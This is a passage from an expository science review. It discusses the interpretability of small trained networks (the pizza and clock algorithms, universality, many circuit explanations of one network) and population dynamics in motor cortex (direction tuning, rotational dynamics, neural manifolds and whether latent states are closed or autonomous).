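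This pattern appeared in transformers and plain MLP networks, with one to four layers. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, which was 59 in the networks above. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm, just as a programmer can write one search procedure with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. They looked at the activity in the first hidden layer before the non-linear function, where the input to each unit is close to

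cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ),

with φ and ψ fixed for that unit. If φ = ψ in every unit, the population states for one circle lie on a flat disc, which is the pizza's set of midpoints at a different scale. If φ and ψ are independent, the states need four dimensions and lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, so the "clock" network had the pizza's disc as well. When they compared hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary and constant attention were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

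This shows that the two networks are alike in one layer, but it does not explain why the networks that Zhong and colleagues measured differed so much in their outputs. The claim of universality also depends on a broad definition of "the same". Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, do learn the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family because the disc is a projection of the torus. But the projection loses information, because it puts the midpoints of all opposite pairs in the same place. The torus keeps those pairs apart, so networks that learn it don't share the pizza's weakness.

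### The same family, different members

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. Another is to carry out one rearrangement of five objects after another, which always gives one of the 120 possible rearrangements. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such operations in the same way. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices ρ, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

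tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(α + β − γ), so the clock is a special case.

A mathematical group usually has several basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them. In one network trained on the rearrangements of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues found two of the six non-trivial representations. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores for the 120 possible answers.

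Networks trained from other random seeds learned different representations, in different numbers and in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of universality. In their experiments, the strong version, that networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, failed, while the weak version, that one set of principles covers all of the networks, held up. They conclude that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand the others.

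Evidence against even the weak version soon appeared. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. McCracken and colleagues think a looser notion of coset also covers modular addition, so the family would still recur, but with a different description. They haven't tested the many groups that lie between these two cases.

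### Many explanations of one network

When two teams train networks in the same way and report different algorithms, either the networks really differ or more than one explanation of each network passes the usual tests. Training more networks can show how much they differ, but not which explanation is correct for any one of them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes exclusive-or and has two hidden layers of three units each. They first listed every subset of the network that includes a path from input to output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then asked which logic gate each unit in a circuit could stand for, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about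 45,500 in all.

A smaller network shows how this can happen. It has two units, u₁ = x + y and u₂ = max(2x + 2y − 1, 0), and outputs 3u₁ − 2u₂.

| Inputs x, y | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of them 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

u₁ computes "x or y" if we count it as "on" at 1 or above, and "x and y" if we count it as "on" only at 2. We can read u₂ in the same two ways. The output is "or, but not and", so we can call u₁ the "or" unit and u₂ the "and" unit, or the other way round. Both readings match the network's output on all four inputs.

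We can tell these readings apart by swapping activities between inputs, as InterpBench did to train its networks. While the network processes (0, 0), we give u₁ the activity it has for (0, 1), which is 1. The output becomes 3, which we can count as a 1, as we should expect if u₁ is the "or" unit. If u₁ were the "and" unit, the output should not have changed, because "and" is false for both inputs.

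But swaps can leave more than one explanation. In their second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for units whose activity could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if every swap had the predicted effect. They found 159 matches in the same small network, including some for each algorithm.

In further experiments they trained many such networks, with hidden layers two to five units wide. As the width increased, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The first pair of figures are undercounts, because that search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten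 zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

These numbers overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units. The 159 matches involve only two algorithms. A network may also contain more than one copy of an algorithm, as the networks with several pizza circles do. Two circuits can then both be correct, so it would be a mistake to look for a test that eliminates one.

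Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it, much as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Another is to prefer the simplest circuit, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one circuit, and rejecting an explanation because it has one more unit than its rival seems arbitrary. They find stricter tests more promising, which would require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including the parts outside the circuit it describes.

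Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite position, that a network contains one true explanation of its own behaviour. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activity at every layer, not only its outputs. This standard would penalise both readings of the two-unit network, since each treats some different activities as the same. Used alone, it would favour a complete copy of the network over any explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be short enough to understand, which conflicts with matching every layer closely.

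### Recurrent networks as models of brain circuits

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use trained networks as models of the brain. They often use recurrent networks, whose activity at each step feeds into the next and so carries information forward in time. Two such networks can differ in their weights, dynamics or behaviour, and it matters which we compare.

Weights are the least reliable guide to whether two networks do a task in the same way. If we exchange the labels of the two units in the network [[0.5, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6]] from the first section, the table becomes [[0.6, 0.2], [0.3, 0.5]]. Every entry has changed, but the network does exactly what it did before. Networks that work differently can also behave alike, because training forces their outputs to agree on the training inputs, and differences may appear only on unfamiliar ones. *Measuring and Controlling Solution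 Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this variation.

Comparisons of dynamics have found a limited variety of solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, and that a simplified description of their dynamics sorted them into a handful of classes. Activity recorded during the trained task partly predicted a network's class, which is encouraging for experimenters because they can record activity more easily than they can measure every connection. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on one task with one objective developed several internal structures, but the relative independence of the units that produced a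 slow rhythm was largely consistent across runs.

Ordinary training may also miss solutions that work. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear map can relate its activity to that of earlier ones. On the tasks tested, normally trained networks tend to hold information in memory by settling into a stable state, or into a region where the state changes very slowly. The penalised networks instead kept the information in patterns of activity that changed continually. Some of them did better than the usual solutions on difficult, unfamiliar versions of the task. So a solution shared by many normally trained networks is evidence of what training tends to produce, but it doesn't show that the task requires that solution. A brain that evolved and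 learned under other pressures may use a different one.

### Generalising from one network to the next

Explaining one network is weak evidence that others with the same design, data and training settings work in the same way. If a different mechanism occurs in a share q of all training runs, the chance that none of n randomly chosen runs uses it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With one network, that chance is above 5% for any q below 95%. If ten networks all agree, the alternative could still occur in about a quarter of runs, and about 60 agreeing networks are needed to lower that share to 5%. Even then, the result holds only for those settings. Zhong and colleagues could get networks to learn the clock algorithm instead of the pizza algorithm by changing the share of ordinary attention.

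Whether a finding carries over to another network also depends on what the finding describes. The values of k and the choice of representations vary from seed to seed, so there is little reason to expect the same ones in the next network. More abstract descriptions may carry over better. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites two 2024 studies, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, as evidence that circuit-level algorithms stay relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that implement them change. A researcher who has found a circuit in a small language model should therefore expect to search for its components again in a larger one, but can reasonably start by looking for the same algorithm.

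Small networks may exaggerate the problem. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point to regularities that recur across many networks and tasks, and argue for a theory of coarse statistics that leaves out most of the detail. They expect such a theory to break down in many small or specially constructed cases. Méloux and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears in large models has to show why.

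Researchers can use an explanation of one network to quickly test the next. For example, they can tell the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm by measuring how the right answer's score depends on a − b, which requires only the network's outputs. This test can't identify an algorithm that nobody has described yet, and two thirds of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not use circles at all.

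## Population trajectories in motor cortex

The networks that add on a clock face arrange numbers in circles that are visible only in the joint activity of many units. Neuroscience's best-known result about population activity also involves circular paths. It comes from motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends movement commands towards the spinal cord, and researchers found it only after several decades of asking what each cell there represents.

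### Direction tuning and the population vector

In *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982) trained four monkeys to move a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it. Of the 323 cells that were active in the task, 241 varied in an orderly way with the direction of movement. Each had a preferred direction in which it fired most. For about three quarters of these cells, the firing rate followed a cosine:

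D = b + c cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of movement, θ₀ the preferred direction, b the cell's average rate over all directions and c the increase at the preferred one. A cell with b = 20 spikes per second, c = 15 and θ₀ = 0° fires at 35 for a movement at 0°, about 31 at 45°, 20 at 90° and 5 at 180°.

The firing rate of one such cell cannot identify a direction, since 31 spikes per second fits a movement 45° to either side of the cell's preferred direction. Few cells responded to only one of the eight directions. Georgopoulos and colleagues suggested that cells with overlapping tuning produce a movement together, but they did not yet know how to combine their activity.

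Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, proposed a way to read movement direction from the activity of many cells, using 224 tuned cells and movements in three dimensions. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction. Its length is the difference between the cell's current firing rate and its baseline rate, and it points the opposite way if the current rate is below baseline. The sum of the arrows is the population vector, which pointed close to the actual direction of movement. When a monkey had to wait before moving, the population vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement.

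Four cells are enough to show why this works. Suppose their preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and c is 1 for each. For a movement at 30°, their contributions are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. A negative contribution points opposite to the cell's preferred direction, so the total is 1.73 along 0° and 1 along 90°, which is an arrow at exactly 30°. The preferred directions have to be spread evenly. If we add a second cell at 0° and another at 180°, the total along 0° doubles and the arrow points at 16°.

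### The search for what each cell represents

The population vector needs many cells, but each cell still has its own meaning, much as each face cell follows one axis of a space of faces. But motor cortex cells also followed variables other than movement direction. Moran and Schwartz (1999), in *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching*, found that the cells' activity also reflects how fast the hand is moving. Kalaska, Cohen and colleagues (1989), in *A comparison of movement direction-related versus load direction-related activity*, used loads to pull monkeys' arms in eight directions and found that the activity of many direction-tuned cells also varied with the load's direction. According to *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex*, similar tuning appears when a monkey resists a force without moving its arm, and changing the arm's posture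 can alter a cell's tuning.

A population vector that points the right way doesn't settle what the cells represent. Scott (2000), in *Population vectors and motor cortex*, discusses a model by Emanuel Todorov in which cells encode muscle activity, and the population vector still tends to point in the direction of movement. A simplified case shows how muscle control can look like direction tuning. Suppose a cell drives two muscles equally, and the activity each muscle needs is a cosine of reach direction, peaking at 0° for one muscle and at 90° for the other. The cell's activity is then proportional to

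cos θ + cos(θ − 90°) = √2 cos(θ − 45°),

so an experimenter would find a cell perfectly tuned to 45°, though its job is to drive muscles.

One response was to add more variables to each cell's tuning function. Wang, Chen and Cui object in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* (2022) that the resulting descriptions become increasingly complicated and do not generalise. Reimer and Hatsopoulos, in *The Problem of Parametric Neural Coding in the Motor System* (2009), contrast motor cortex with early vision and hearing, where there are theoretical reasons to think that cells are tuned to variables fundamental to the processing.

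A cell's tuning could even change within one trial. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, recorded from three monkeys that saw a target and waited for a signal before reaching. In the four data sets, the average correlation between a cell's reach preferences during the wait and during the movement was only 0.21, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.13, and some cells reversed their preferences. Many researchers had assumed that activity during the wait is a weaker version of the activity during the movement, which would mean that a cell prefers the same reaches in both periods.

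### Rotations during reaching

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) instead studied how the population state changes over time. They used nine data sets from four monkeys, with 27 to 108 kinds of reach per data set. Some reaches were straight and others curved around barriers. The recordings included 469 single neurons and another 364 signals from implanted electrode arrays, some of which combined several cells.

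The analysis, called jPCA, starts from each cell's average firing rate for each kind of reach. The researchers subtracted the average over all reaches, so that only the differences between reaches remained, and reduced the data to six principal components. They then fitted the rule

dx/dt = M x,

where x is the state in those six dimensions. They allowed only matrices in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. In two dimensions such a matrix has the form

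M = [[0, −ω], [ω, 0]].

From the state (1, 0), the matrix gives a change of (0, ω), at right angles to the state. The change is at right angles to every other state too, so the state stays the same distance from the centre and circles it at ω radians per second. With six dimensions, the matrix describes up to three such rotations in separate planes. The researchers plotted the data in the plane with the fastest fitted rotation.

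Over the 200 milliseconds analysed, the population state rotated in the same direction for all kinds of reach, even those that went opposite ways or curved in opposite directions. The plane of this rotation captured 28% of the variance on average, compared with 29% for the second and third principal components together, so the rotation is not a minor pattern that the method extracted from noise. Most data sets had two or three such planes, which together captured 50 to 70% of the variance.

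A method designed to find rotations could find them in almost any data, so Churchland and colleagues also ran it on data other than neural recordings. They simulated cells tuned to the hand's velocity and speed, and cells tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). They also recorded the monkeys' muscles, with 6 to 12 recordings per data set. None of these showed consistent rotations. In the neural data, the rotation-only matrix fitted nearly as well as the best matrix of any kind, while for the simulated cells it did much worse. This comparison shows that rotations account for most of what a linear rule can capture in the neural data, but it does not show how much of the activity a linear rule captures.

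Muscle activity did not rotate, but rotations could have produced it. Churchland and colleagues simulated two rotations at fixed speeds (2.8 and 0.3 turns per second in one data set) and added them together to model the activity of a shoulder muscle. The sums correlated with the recordings at 0.97 to 0.99. The model was very flexible because the size and starting point of each rotation could differ for every kind of reach, so the close fit shows only that rotations could drive a muscle this way.

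The model also predicted, surprisingly, that fast and slow reaches use rotations of the same speed. In two monkeys trained to reach at both speeds, the rotation was slightly slower for the fast reaches, at 8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one animal and 12.2 against 13.5 in the other. Fast reaches had larger rotations. This is evidence against the idea that a faster movement is the same activity played back more quickly.

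### Preparation as a starting state

The starting point of each reach's neural trajectory in the rotating plane depended on the activity during preparation, and the later path followed from that point. Churchland and colleagues inferred that preparation sets the initial state of a dynamical system, and that the activity during movement is how the system then evolves.

A population state that rotates according to a fixed rule would explain why single cells seemed so inconsistent. Suppose the state for one kind of reach starts at angle φ on a circle of radius r, and a cell's rate follows the horizontal coordinate. The cell's activity is r cos φ during preparation, −r sin φ after a quarter turn, and −r cos φ after half a turn. After half a turn, the cell's preferences among reaches are exactly the reverse of its preferences during preparation. After a quarter turn, they are uncorrelated with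 its preferences during preparation if the starting angles of the different reaches are spread evenly around the circle.

Churchland and colleagues do not claim to know the circuit that produces the rotations. In their fitted rule, one dimension of the activity increases the other, which in turn decreases the first, but the connections between cells need not follow the same pattern. The circuit may also extend to the spinal cord and other regions outside cortex. Whether motor cortex produces the rotations by itself is a separate question. For example, *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in both motor and somatosensory cortex when a load pushes a monkey's arm.

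Rotations also appear in people. In *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements*, Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015) recorded from two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys motor neurons, as they moved a cursor with a finger on a touchpad. The main plane captured 61% of the variance in one participant and 27% in the other. Pandarinath and colleagues acknowledge that the method is more likely to find spurious rotations with only eight directions of movement than with the monkeys' 27 or more. The disease had probably also changed the participants' motor cortex.

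The pattern does not extend to all movements of the arm and hand. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* found rotations during reaching, but they were weak or absent during grasping. *Condition-Dependent Neural Dimensions Progressively Shift during Reach to Grasp* (Rouse and Schieber, 2018) used a task that combined the two and found paths that rotated somewhat but were much less orderly than in reaching alone.

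### Could simpler features produce the rotations?

Churchland and colleagues had shuffled their data to check that the method does not create rotations. In one control, which Pandarinath and colleagues repeated, they inverted each electrode's activity in a separately chosen random half of the conditions, and the consistent rotations disappeared. But this shuffle also destroys the correlations between cells, so real data might show more consistent rotations than shuffled data simply because cells in a circuit are correlated.

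In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, who had helped design the original method, tested this possibility with surrogate data. These were random artificial recordings with the same averages, and the same covariances across times, cells and conditions, as the real ones. The surrogates therefore kept the smooth firing rates, correlated cells and similar responses to similar reaches. Such surrogates often show some rotation, which makes them a stricter test than shuffled data. The recordings from motor cortex still followed a linear dynamical rule better than the surrogates did.

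Two years later, Lebedev and colleagues (2019) raised a different objection in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*. They reanalysed the monkey data and argued that the rotations follow from the order in which the cells' activity peaks. If the cells peak in a similar order for all reaches, the method will find rotations.

Population activity can rotate even when the cells don't influence each other, as an example with two cells shows. Let s(t) be a brief rise and fall in activity. After we subtract the average over reaches, let the first cell's activity be g s(t) and the second's g s(t − d), where d is a delay and g is a number that depends on the reach. With the first cell's activity on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, the state moves right, then up, then back to the centre when g is positive, and left,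 then down, then back when g is negative. Both paths are anticlockwise, so all the reaches turn in the same direction.

The two results are compatible. The surrogates preserve the covariance across times and the covariance across cells, but not the links between particular cells and particular times, such as a fixed order of peaks. Real data could therefore score higher than the surrogates because of the sequence that Lebedev and colleagues describe.

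Sequential activity does not rule out a dynamical system either, because cells would also peak one after another in a network whose state rotates. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found strong rotations in a trained recurrent network, where the units are known to drive one another, but still describes the rotations as essentially a by-product of sequential activity. Wang and colleagues conclude that later work tends to accept both that the oscillating structure is a by-product and that a dynamical system explains reaching better than tuning does.

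Rotating patterns make up a large share of the activity in motor cortex, and neither simple tuning to movement nor ordinary correlations account for them. The evidence that these rotations reflect a mechanism that generates the movement is much weaker, because recordings alone cannot distinguish cells that drive one another in sequence from cells that receive the same input after different delays.

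### Manifolds across tasks, days and animals

Other evidence for low-dimensional structure in motor cortex does not depend on rotations. The most direct comes from an experiment by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in which monkeys moved a computer cursor with activity in their motor cortex. The researchers first found the low-dimensional space that the activity normally occupied, then changed the rule that turned activity into cursor movement. Some new rules needed only patterns within that space, while others needed patterns outside it.

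For example, suppose two cells' firing rates always rise and fall together. Reversing the cursor's response to their joint activity would be a change within the manifold, because the monkey could still control the cursor with patterns it already produces. A rule that moves the cursor only when one rate rises and the other falls would require a new pattern. Within a session of a few hours, the monkeys readily learned the first type of rule and did much worse with the second. Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn rules requiring patterns outside the manifold when they trained over several days. The manifold is therefore better understood as a limit on rapid learning than as a fixed boundary.

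Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, asked whether different tasks use the same manifold. Three monkeys performed either several wrist tasks or two reaching and grasping tasks. The activity of single units correlated weakly across tasks, averaging 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the reaching and grasping tasks. For each task, the researchers took 12 principal components, which captured about 73% of the variance.

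They compared two such spaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. The first three averaged 8°, 11° and 15°. An angle counted as significantly small if it fell below a threshold set using surrogate data, which kept the covariances over time and across targets but not across cells. The thresholds were 31°, 39° and 45°. The 12 components from one task also captured 83% as much of a second task's variance as the second task's own 12 components did. The tasks all involved trained hand and arm movements, so the similarity may not extend to a monkey's other behavior.

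Comparing recordings across days or animals is harder, because electrodes pick up different cells over time and no cell in one brain has an exact partner in another. Researchers therefore use a linear map to align the latent variables from two recordings. Gallego and colleagues reported in 2020 that the latent activity of monkeys during reaching stayed stable for up to two years, although the recorded cells changed. Mostafa Safaie and colleagues (2023) found similar latent activity in different monkeys that performed the same task, and in different mice. A decoder trained on one animal could decode another's movements. Part of this similarity comes from the animals doing the same thing, but Safaie and colleagues showed with artificial networks that similar behaviour does not guarantee similar latent activity.

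### Does the number of dimensions keep growing?

Manifolds are a useful summary only if they have far fewer dimensions than there are cells, and researchers disagree about whether this will hold as recordings grow. Gallego and colleagues found nearly the same components using only 60% of their units, and concluded that recordings of about 100 units give a reliable estimate. But their recordings averaged 66 units, so they were comparing about 40 units with 66, which is weak evidence about recordings of 10,000.

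The number of dimensions also depends on which part of the activity a researcher analyzes. Rouse and Schieber recorded from two monkeys that reached for four objects in different locations, with 24 combinations of object and location. They separated the activity common to all combinations from the activity that distinguished one from another. Two components accounted for 90% of the common activity, but the distinguishing activity needed 23 in one monkey and 16 in the other. During each trial, the main dimensions of the distinguishing activity also shifted from mostly reflecting location to mostly reflecting the object. A flat space fitted to a whole trial would not reveal that shift.

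Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2017 that simple tasks limit the dimensionality of neural activity. At any one moment, the average activity for eight reach directions gives only eight points. After we subtract their mean, these points span at most seven dimensions, whether the recording has 100 cells or a million. Activity changes smoothly over time, so including more time points adds dimensions only slowly. On this view, low measured dimensionality may reflect the experiment more than the brain, and more varied behaviour should reveal more dimensions.

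Large recordings from mice support the same conclusion. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 cells in visual cortex while mice saw thousands of images, and found that the variance of the nth principal component fell roughly as 1/n. If every component followed that rule, the first ten would capture 56% of the variance with 100 cells but only 30% with 10,000. Jason Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million cells across mouse cortex and found that the number of reliable dimensions kept growing with the number of cells. However, 16 dimensions that correlated with behaviour contained half of the variance, and the many remaining dimensions had no obvious connection to what the mice did or sensed.

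These results come from a different species, and from other areas or the whole cortical surface, so they do not refute the findings in monkeys. But they make it risky to treat a figure such as 12 as a property of motor cortex. The extra dimensions might have nothing to do with reaching, or they might carry signals to or from other areas. Recording 100 cells during a few trained movements would be unlikely to distinguish these possibilities.

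## Whether the low-dimensional state of motor cortex predicts its own future

A dozen latent variables can summarise most of the activity in motor cortex at any given moment of a reach. To fully replace a description of the individual cells, these variables would also have to be closed, meaning that their current values and the inputs are enough to predict their later values.

Many researchers think motor cortex meets an even stricter condition while a monkey carries out a prepared reach. If preparation sets the starting state, as Churchland and colleagues inferred in 2012, the activity might then unfold without any further input, much as a pendulum swings by itself once someone lets go of it. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, write the idea as

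dr/dt = A r + b + u(t),

where r is the list of firing rates, A stands for the connections within motor cortex, b is a constant and u(t) is the input from everywhere else. The hypothesis of autonomous dynamics holds that u(t) is negligible once the movement has begun.

### A summary of the cells or a system that drives them

Of the two readings of a manifold that Fehrman and Meliza distinguish, only the generative one implies closure. They write the descriptive reading as

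z = G x,

where x is the activity of the cells and z a shorter list computed from it. The generative reading goes the other way:

x = F z + noise.

Here z has its own dynamics, and any activity that F z does not account for is noise that does not affect what happens next. The generative reading therefore assumes that z is closed.

Fitting the second equation to a recording does not test that assumption, because the standard methods use only which cells vary together, not the order of the recorded moments. Shuffling those moments would destroy any dynamics, but principal component analysis and factor analysis would still return the same directions.

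A network can satisfy both readings if its connections have the right form. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, describe networks in which the cells affect one another only through a few weighted sums of their activity. Call the sums κ = N r, where N is a table of weights. Each cell relaxes towards a level that depends only on these sums and the input:

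τ dr/dt = −r + φ(κ, u),

where τ is how slowly the cells respond. Multiplying both sides by N gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + N φ(κ, u).

The equation for κ no longer contains the activity of individual cells, so κ's future depends only on its current value and the input. The sums summarise the cells' activity and also determine how each cell's activity changes next.

These equations suggest an experiment in which we raise the activity of some cells and lower that of others so that the sums stay the same. If the equations hold, the disturbance will fade at the speed of the individual cells and κ will continue on the same course. In a network with other connections, the same disturbance could change the course of κ. Motor cortex may or may not have connections of the right form, and a recording of undisturbed activity can easily fail to show whether it does.

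### Why a good fit does not show closure

Let two variables change at each step by the rules

x₁′ = 0.9 x₁ + x₂
x₂′ = 0.5 x₂ + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 1 and is independent from step to step. Once the system has settled, its variances no longer change, so each must equal its own value one step later. Writing V₁ and V₂ for the variances and C for the covariance, we get

V₂ = 0.25 V₂ + 1, so V₂ = 1.33
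C = 0.45 C + 0.5 V₂, so C = 1.21
V₁ = 0.81 V₁ + 1.8 C + V₂, so V₁ = 18.50.

The first variable, x₁, therefore accounts for 18.50/19.83, or 93%, of the total variance. Its correlation with its next value is (0.9 V₁ + C)/V₁ = 0.966, so its current value also predicts 93% of the variance in its next value. The first principal component lies within about 4° of x₁. A researcher who found this in a recording would probably keep x₁, discard x₂ and report simple, predictable dynamics.

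But if we add 1 to the discarded variable x₂ at one step, x₁ rises above its expected course by 1, 1.4, 1.51 and 1.48 over the next four steps, so the effect grows before it fades.

The right test of closure is whether the discarded variable would improve the prediction:

| Summary | Share of total variance | Share of its own next-step variance it predicts | The same with both variables known |
|---|---|---|---|
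| x₁ | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| x₂ | 7% | 25% | 25% |

The small variable predicts its own future poorly, but it is closed because the part it misses is noise that x₁ doesn't predict either. The large variable is not closed, even though it predicts its own future well.

The 93% reflects how slowly x₁ changes. Guessing that x₁ will keep its current value also accounts for 93% of its next-step variance. x₁ predicts only 2% of the variance in its change from one step to the next. The method that Churchland and colleagues used on motor cortex in 2012 fits rates of change, which is a harder test than predicting the next value, but it doesn't show whether the discarded dimensions would improve the prediction.

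In some recordings they may well help. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) fitted a recurrent network to large-scale recordings made during a decision task. It separated the dimensions that follow the stimulus, the choice or the movement from all the others. In the fitted network, activity in the other dimensions drove the path of the decision by growing temporarily, as the push to x₂ does. Confirming that this happens in the brain would require stimulating those dimensions in an animal.

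In the example, x₂ could be activity in motor cortex that the researcher discarded, or activity in another part of the brain that nobody recorded. In the second case, x₁ has a description that is closed but not autonomous, as long as x₂ counts as a known input. Most of the experiments on motor cortex concern this second case.

### Rotations that come from a loop

Ordinary recordings can't separate the cortex's own contribution from that of its inputs. Suppose a measured quantity goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. A rule that multiplies it by 0.8 at each step fits perfectly, but a rule that multiplies it by 0.5 and adds an input of 0.3 at the first step and 0.24 at the second fits just as well. For any recorded path and any assumed connections, some input would reproduce the path.

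Suppose a quantity in motor cortex halves at each step on its own, but also receives an input that is always 0.3 times its current value, as it might if another region were responding to the cortex and sending its response back. While that loop is intact, the state of the cortex predicts its own future perfectly. If we cut the loop, the quantity just halves at each step. So a state can predict its own future even when the tissue that holds it can't produce that future alone.

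Hari Teja Kalidindi, Kevin Cross and colleagues (2021) built a loop of this kind in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*. Their artificial network controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles, and received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. They trained the network to hold the arm still while loads pushed on it. When a load moved the hand by about 3 centimetres, the network reversed the movement within 300 to 400 milliseconds.

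They then applied the 2012 analysis to the network, to the simulated arm, and to 553 cells from the motor cortex of monkeys that did a similar task. The figures are shares of the variance in the rate of change that each rule explains:

| Signals | Rotation-only rule | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network, output layer | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Network, input layer | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Joint angles and velocities | 0.39 | 0.48 |
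| Muscle activity | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The network's activity rotated much more strongly than surrogate data with the same covariances (a median of 0.27 for the output layer under the rotation-only rule). It still rotated when the researchers removed all connections between units in the same layer. That network has no recurrence of its own, so the rotations must come from the loop through the arm. Feedback from the arm was enough to reconstruct the output layer's rotating activity almost exactly (0.99).

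In the monkeys, the rotations also appeared in somatosensory and parietal cortex, and during reaching as well as in response to loads. They were weak in one animal, where the rotation-only rule explained 21% of the variance. The result removes the best-known argument for autonomy, because a system that depends on feedback throughout a movement can rotate too. The result doesn't show that the monkeys' motor cortex lacks strong recurrence. Even the best linear rule explained only half of the variance in the monkeys' data, and the rest could be noise, non-linear dynamics, or input that does not follow from the cortical state.

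### Silencing the thalamus during a reach

A more direct test is to interfere with the cortex or its inputs and see whether the pattern continues. Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) did this in mice trained to reach for, grab and eat food. In some mice, light activated inhibitory cells in motor cortex, and in others it activated one of two types of excitatory cell. Either way, the light forced the cortex into an abnormal, roughly constant state, and the mice did not start to reach.

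When the light went off, cortical activity on some trials went straight from the abnormal state into the pattern that controls reaching, and on others it never produced the pattern. If the cortex had to begin from a particular starting state, its activity should have returned there first and then run through the normal pattern. Sauerbrei and colleagues concluded that whether the pattern appeared probably depended on external input. But they recorded only 100 to 155 cells for each type of mouse, so they may have missed a difference in the cortex's state between the two kinds of trial.

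They then silenced the thalamus, a deep brain structure that sends signals to the cortex. This disturbed both cortical activity and limb movement at every stage of the reach. They also stimulated the endings of thalamic cells in motor cortex, at 4, 10 and 40 pulses per second according to Magnusson and Leventhal (2021), in *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"*. The amount of disruption varied with the frequency.

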